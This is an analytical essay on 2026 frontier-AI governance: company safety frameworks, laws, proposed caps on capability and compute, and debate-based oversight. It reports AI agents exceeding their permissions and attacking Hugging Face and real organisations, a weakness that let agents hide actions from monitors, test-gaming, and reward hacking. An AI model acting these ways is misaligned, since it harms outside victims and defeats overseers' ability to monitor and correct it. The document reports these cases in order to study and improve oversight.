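OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, cited it as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. The framework has a relevant written rule, which asks for evidence that a model follows instructions, but it sets no pass mark, so the decision depended largely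 on OpenAI's judgement.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The problems with GPT-6.1 suggest that good behaviour in one version does not reliably carry over to the next, so a developer has to test each new version.

OpenAI has since added checks that do not depend on a capability threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before public release. These checks are better suited to September's failures, which came from what models did with abilities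 they already had. However, OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so enforcement remains a problem.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, had included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies set the pace.

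Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it made this decision independently of any security incidents. If so, the delay came from Anthropic's own judgement, though it also suited the company, whose chief executive was publicly calling for slower progress.

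OpenAI kept a written duty to halt and Anthropic gave up its pledge, yet both paused for a few weeks after accidents. That suggests the accidents mattered more than the wording of the companies' rules. But a pledge to pause is most useful when managers want to continue. In these cases they seem to have wanted to stop, and neither company's rule has been publicly tested when they didn't.

### Laws and the White House accord

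Public rules can add an enforcer outside the company's control. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so failing to keep a commitment in the framework can violate the law.

Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The framework can be read either way, because it lists those safeguards as a requirement for the High level but mentions long-range autonomy when explaining the risk. Companies have a reason to word their commitments vaguely if the law enforces them.

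| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | More than 10^25 operations of training compute, or a decision by the Commission | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026 |
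| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Public accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue levels as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
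| White House accord | None | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | None | Companies signed it in September 2026 |

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour, so a single fine of that size in California would barely affect it. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. State laws may still matter because they force developers to report incidents and to publish promises that employees and journalists can compare with what the company does.

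All three laws use training compute as a trigger because regulators can estimate it before anyone tests the model. But compute becomes a worse guide to ability as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could take about 10^25 two years later, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model without reaching California's threshold. The EU sensibly guards against this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold, but that works only if the Commission learns about them.

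The accord is weaker than any of these laws. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. The article's writer, who spent 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noticed that the accord sets no standards. An outside auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but the accord does not define how good those controls must be or when a company must stop. Reports differ on which companies signed it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

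On the same day, 29 September, President Trump signed an order that federal agencies should call AI "Super Intelligence". The order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The wording could matter if Congress ever regulates superintelligence in the usual sense, because the order's definition covers even ordinary AI software.

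### Whether these rules weaken as AI improves

Some argue that rules of this kind work worst when people need them most. Courts find it harder to decide who is liable as systems act more independently. Auditors can test only a small part of what a system might do, and that part shrinks as the system becomes more capable. Companies regulate themselves well when they give up little by doing so, but competition makes restraint harder once a more capable model promises a large advantage. The National Law Review makes the related point that most current frameworks assume a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene in time. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, people may not take part in the most important decisions.

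The Hugging Face attack only partly supports the argument about liability. Hundreds of agents took part, but nobody needed to work out which one was responsible, because OpenAI ran them all. It was harder to connect the attack with OpenAI, which took days to recognise its own agents. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a victim cannot sue without knowing what happened. Attacks would also be much harder to trace if agents ran on stolen or freely copied models.

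A more basic limit of liability is that damage in the worst cases could exceed what a developer can pay. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that would go bankrupt after causing $100 billion of damage has no further financial reason to avoid causing $500 billion. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters, but no insurer can cover an AI takeover.

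Audits have worked better than the argument implies they would. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI also set agents to attack its own research systems, and they found more weaknesses. More capable AI can evidently help auditors, so testing doesn't have to fall behind.

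But this help is useful only if people can trust the AI systems providing it. In a statement on superintelligence in late 2026, OpenAI wrote that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Auditors also depend on developers for access, and a model that detects a test can behave well only during the test.

The National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation. A stockbroking firm remains responsible for its trading software and must name the people who supervise it. An AI company could similarly name a senior person who has the authority to stop a system and understands it well enough to know when to. The duties could be stricter for more autonomous systems. This is a good way to make up for small fines, because a manager can lose their career over a failure for which the company is fined only half an hour's revenue.

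Making a firm responsible for a system does not ensure that its staff will stop the system in time. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm was clearly responsible, but its supervisors did not act quickly enough. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they should pause the activity. An hour would have been too long at Knight Capital, and it could be much too long with a system that acts faster and is trying to avoid being stopped.

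The evidence on self-regulation is mixed. Anthropic weakened its written promise because of competition, which fits the argument. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both later paused while competition was intense, and OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Their promises were a poor guide to their behaviour, which was more cautious than you would expect if they were simply racing.

However, the pauses were short. METR found that AI time horizons double every 131 days. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of that time, and Anthropic's six-week delay was about a third of it. If making a model safe took a year, a company that stopped alone would fall almost three doublings behind. No voluntary framework has yet held a company back for anything like that long. OpenAI now says that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable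 standards, and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge.

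## Limiting how far AI may exceed people

A capability threshold in a company's framework takes effect once a model has the dangerous ability. By then somebody can steal the model, copy it or decide it is safe enough to use. Many researchers, politicians and company leaders therefore want limits that apply before anyone builds such a model. Some would ban superintelligence, some would cap how far AI may exceed people, and others would only slow progress.

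### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would make a ban permanent. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

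A ban on AI that exceeds people has to describe systems nobody has built. Lawmakers could list forbidden abilities, but developers usually discover what a model can do by testing it after training. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers a more practical rule, which would forbid AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans, and allow AI that lacks at least one of these. A program could then be far better than any chemist at designing drugs, as long as it did little else. The weak point is autonomy, because a programmer can often turn a general model that answers questions into an agent by adding software, and a few weeks of this work might be enough to make a legal model illegal.

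Under MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing safe applications. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

### A cap relative to people

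On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI thinks that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

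One of those details is what counts as human ability. If it includes what people can do with AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, every better model makes people more capable too, and the cap would rise whenever a company reached it. If OpenAI means people without AI, the best models are already ahead of most people in mathematics and hacking, and somebody has to decide how large a lead to allow. InfoCom notes that OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

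### Slowing the rate of progress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants slower progress but opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

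Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he expects that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and how fast to develop AI, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

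In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for American legislation. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing this to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

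If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would allow 26. A waiting period therefore matters more as progress speeds up. A company could weaken it by making each generation a larger improvement, or by arguing that a new model was not significantly better than the last.

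In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. If the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small, he expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run gains only two or three days in his model, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

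All these figures are medians of wide distributions from a speculative model. But the gap between six weeks and three days is large enough to suggest that rules have to restrict research as well as training runs. Lifland would cap the computing power companies use for AI research, but would prefer to pause that research altogether.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control of AI, and his approach would require a cap on the rate of progress. As Zvi points out, Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one.

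### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure progress across companies. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues for perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

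perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity uses a geometric average, so a model that gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 would also score 8.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model started producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave each correct token an average probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. These probabilities are high partly because the test text is OpenAI's own code, and code is more predictable than most prose. The improvement compounds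 over successive tokens, so for a typical run of ten, the model at 0.76 gives the correct sequence about ten times as much probability as GPT-3.5 does.

Perplexity probably tracks dangerous ability, because a model has to capture something of how mathematicians or hackers work to predict the next line of a proof or a cyberattack. Better prediction could therefore bring abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss because nobody has thought to test for them. Those benchmarks also become useless once models score full marks.

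But perplexity doesn't measure most of what developers add after the first stage of training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came almost three years apart. Time horizons grew from minutes to hours over that period. A rule that barred models from scoring more than slightly below GPT-4 on perplexity would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

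Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same page the same probability, with a total loss of 80. If one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their scores, measured as loss per token, are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would fix this. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the score of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is valid only because Microsoft used the same tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's private test text.

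Companies normally want low perplexity, but a binding cap would also give a company close to it a reason to make its score look worse. The company could leave most code out of the training data, producing a model that did badly on OpenAI's test but was still excellent at biology. Regulators would need varied test texts that developers could not see in advance.

Perplexity also does not provide the comparison with people that OpenAI wants. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predict the next token better than humans do, so a human score would not help determine where to set the cap.

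PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. He wants companies to stop at the limit until they can understand and monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify how to measure that milestone or who would verify it. For now, perplexity seems more useful as an early warning than as a legal limit.

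### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Outsiders can check training compute more easily, because it takes a lot of hardware. A rough formula is

C = n · f · u · t

where n is the number of chips, f is how many operations each can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and t is the training time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a developer needs about 29,000 of them to do 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would draw tens of megawatts of power, and a building that uses so much electricity is hard to hide.

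Only a few companies make specialised AI chips, so Aguirre thinks governments can enforce limits through the supply chain. A regulator could register each chip at the factory and record who buys it. Developers would report, in a standard form, how much computing they use to train and run models. Inspectors could then compare the reports with the chips on site, the electricity bills and the computers' logs. Aguirre also wants security features built into the chips, like those in phones. For example, a chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence.

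A chip register shows how much a company could compute but not what it computed. A company could disguise a training run as ordinary customer use. To tell the difference, inspectors need to see much of what the machines are running, and companies will resist that if the inspectors might pass secrets to a rival country.

The register also has to cover small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations.

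Limits on training do not stop a company from running millions of copies of a finished model. Aguirre would therefore also cap the computing power that AI systems use in operation, to limit how fast they can work.

### How a fixed limit loses its force

Better algorithms would weaken a cap on training compute, just as they weaken California's threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a system that takes C₀ operations to train today will take C₀/g^t in t years. The table shows this for a system that takes 10^26 operations today, along with the number of H100s needed to train it in 100 days.

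| Years from now | Compute if it falls threefold a year | H100s | Compute if it falls sixfold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

Even MIRI's much lower limit of 10^24 would permit such a system after about 4.2 years at threefold annual gains, or 2.6 years at sixfold. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and a cluster of 130 chips fits in one room.

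This is why MIRI would also forbid some research. That part of the treaty would be much harder to enforce, because a few people working on an idea are harder to detect than a data centre. Still, new algorithms need experiments, so a cap on research compute could slow efficiency gains. A compute limit on its own would probably provide a delay of a few years.

### What slower progress would cost

Limiting AI could delay cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre replies that people can get most of the benefits from powerful tools without building autonomous general systems. Nobody knows how much medical progress depends on such systems. Limits on new models would at least let scientists keep using existing ones.

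About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a year's delay caused all of those deaths, which is far too pessimistic. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of eight billion people is 60 million. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way, although a takeover might not kill everyone. If he is even close to right, a modest reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand could reasonably refuse to wait, on this rough calculation.

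Limits might also concentrate power. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that some critics question whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established AI companies more influence over standards. Gupta notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% after Amodei's second essay. The rise fits the critics' concern but is weak evidence for it, because share prices move for many reasons.

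Amodei would let the government block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Aguirre replies that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more, in a few companies or in whoever took them over. This argument works well for a ban that applies to everyone but badly for a scheme that exempts a government's own project, because the exempt project would have no competitors.

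### Theft and defection

A company that stops training gives thieves time to catch up. They might steal its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or distill the model by training a cheaper one on its answers. Amodei wants stronger protection against both, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic is using its own delay partly to strengthen its security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

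The risk of theft seems a better argument for securing models than for continuing to train them. A thief who steals today's best model only reaches today's level, but if a company keeps training with poor security, each new model gives the thief something better to steal. A pause still narrows the leader's advantage over a rival that keeps training.

Defection by a rival is harder to answer. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre lists four ways a race can end. The racers can stop by agreement or under outside force, one can win and stop the rest, they can destroy each other's ability to continue, or several can reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a country that seemed about to win would invite sabotage or war, because its rivals would expect to lose their power permanently.

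Amodei hopes to avoid this choice by preserving the American lead. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies could slow down without falling behind. Lifland answers that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could.

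Much of the dispute depends on how long the safety work would take. A lead might be enough if the work takes months, but one country cannot do it alone if it takes a decade, and export controls may make agreement harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

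### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they agreed on further talks in November and a communication channel for AI incidents.

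The United States calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet around a summit on 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. The terms announced by then included no inspections and no limit on what either country may build.

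Even the incident channel needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, so in a similar case Washington might not know enough to warn Beijing in time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

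Cold War arms control is somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles took another nine years. An AI agreement might likewise start with the largest data centres, which satellites can photograph, and leave small clusters for later. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, small clusters would matter within about three years.

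## How people can check work they could not do themselves

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without knowing how to design a chip. Enforcing other rules requires much harder judgments. Someone has to decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, or whether an AI system's account of its own work is true, and that person may be far less capable than the system. People can enforce such rules only if checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

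### Why checking can be easier than doing

The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published an example of this kind of checking in 1977. Suppose a computer multiplies two matrices (square grids of numbers), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports that the product is C. The product has 10^8 entries, and working out each one directly takes 10,000 multiplications, so repeating the whole calculation takes about 10^12.

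Freivalds' test is much cheaper. The checker picks r, a column of 10,000 random zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If the checker works out Br first, every step is multiplying a grid by a column, and each such product takes 10^8 multiplications. Each check needs three of these products, so twenty checks with fresh random columns take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications, less than 1% of the original work.

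The two sides always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong. To see why, let D = AB − C, so that the test checks whether Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes one entry of Dr by that nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry of Dr zero. A wrong answer therefore passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and passes 20 checks with a probability of less than one in a million.

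Ordinary spot checks would do far worse. If C had one wrong entry, recalculating 20 random entries would find it about once in five million tries. Freivalds' test works because each random column mixes all the entries together, so an error anywhere can affect the result.

The checker doesn't have to trust the computer or understand its method. But the columns have to stay secret until the computer has given its answer, and the question needs an exact definition of a right answer. Many questions people would like to ask a superintelligence have no such definition.

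### Checking by asking questions

A checker can test some claims by questioning whoever makes them, even without a proof the checker could read. Suppose you are colour-blind and someone tells you that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You put the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. Someone who sees the colours will always know. Someone who is bluffing has an even chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so after 20 correct answers you can be almost certain that the colours differ.

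In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited power. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question, however long the solution takes. For some of them, every known method would need longer than the age of the universe to solve them.

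In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their formal result that debate with optimal play can answer questions in PSPACE even if the judge is limited to polynomial time. If the same judge could read only one written argument, it could answer only questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

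Debate gains this advantage by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the intermediate result at the halfway point. If their answers differ, they disagree about something in the first half, and if the answers match, the disagreement is in the second. The judge then repeats the question on the disputed half. After about 20 such questions, the systems disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

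However, "optimal play" assumes that the debater with the right answer can find the flaw in the other's argument. A long argument can contain an error that neither side can locate, even though every step looks plausible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes theoretical work that tries to reduce this problem by changing the rules of debate. Arguments about policy are also harder to divide into steps than calculations are, and a judge might get even a single step wrong.

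### Debate with real judges

In the best-known early test of debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two AI debaters a story that the judge could not read and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

But the debaters could quote passages the judge had never seen, so debate was partly a way to get information to the judge. It helped less in experiments where judges could see the text. A superintelligence would know things its judges didn't, so the set-up is relevant. Judges also need help, though, when they have all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

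Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment and chose little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

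Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which might be wrong, and replied to the judge's questions. Accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because judges chose between two statements and guessing would have scored 50%. With roughly 100 people in that version, luck could produce a score of 57.6%. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the answers of groups and giving confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is still poor accuracy for deciding whether a powerful system is telling the truth.

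Consultancy matters because most people already use AI this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In earlier consultancy experiments, many human judges went wrong because the AI obscured the relevant evidence. An official who closely questions one chatbot about its advice may feel careful without becoming any more accurate.

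AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. On panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time. A regulator that uses several AI reviewers would be wise to choose them from different developers.

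### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found a condition that seemed to predict when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. In one pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%.

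Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, including that one. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no difference.

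As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairings are too few to establish a general law. Still, the finding suggests a test that people could run with little effort before relying on an AI critic, since both conditions can be measured on problems with known answers. A judge can't use this test to determine when to trust the critic on problems without known answers.

Debate can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model gets a reward when an AI judge approves of its answer, so it may learn to win approval for wrong answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept its gains.

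Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, but keeping it matters more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Writing more also seems to have helped AI out-argue elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Regulators might want to limit the length of what AI systems submit to them, though a short critique may leave out details the judge needs, as Kenton and colleagues warn about their own limit.

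In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that oversight succeeded less often in their tests as the gap in ability between overseer and system widened. None of these experiments involved a system that far surpassed its judges at nearly everything. They support using debate when a question has a definite answer and a capable critic is available, but they give much less reason to think that debate would let an ordinary person supervise a superintelligence.

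### Mathematics that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

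Lean, a proof assistant, makes checking a proof much easier than finding one. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement may take only a few lines when the proof fills hundreds of pages. In principle, a mathematician who could neither find nor follow the proof can still be confident that the theorem is true.

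Human readers have to check the results that have no Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledged that some might contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error was in one paper, and the other two used its construction. If researchers build on results faster than anyone checks them, one mistake could affect many more papers.

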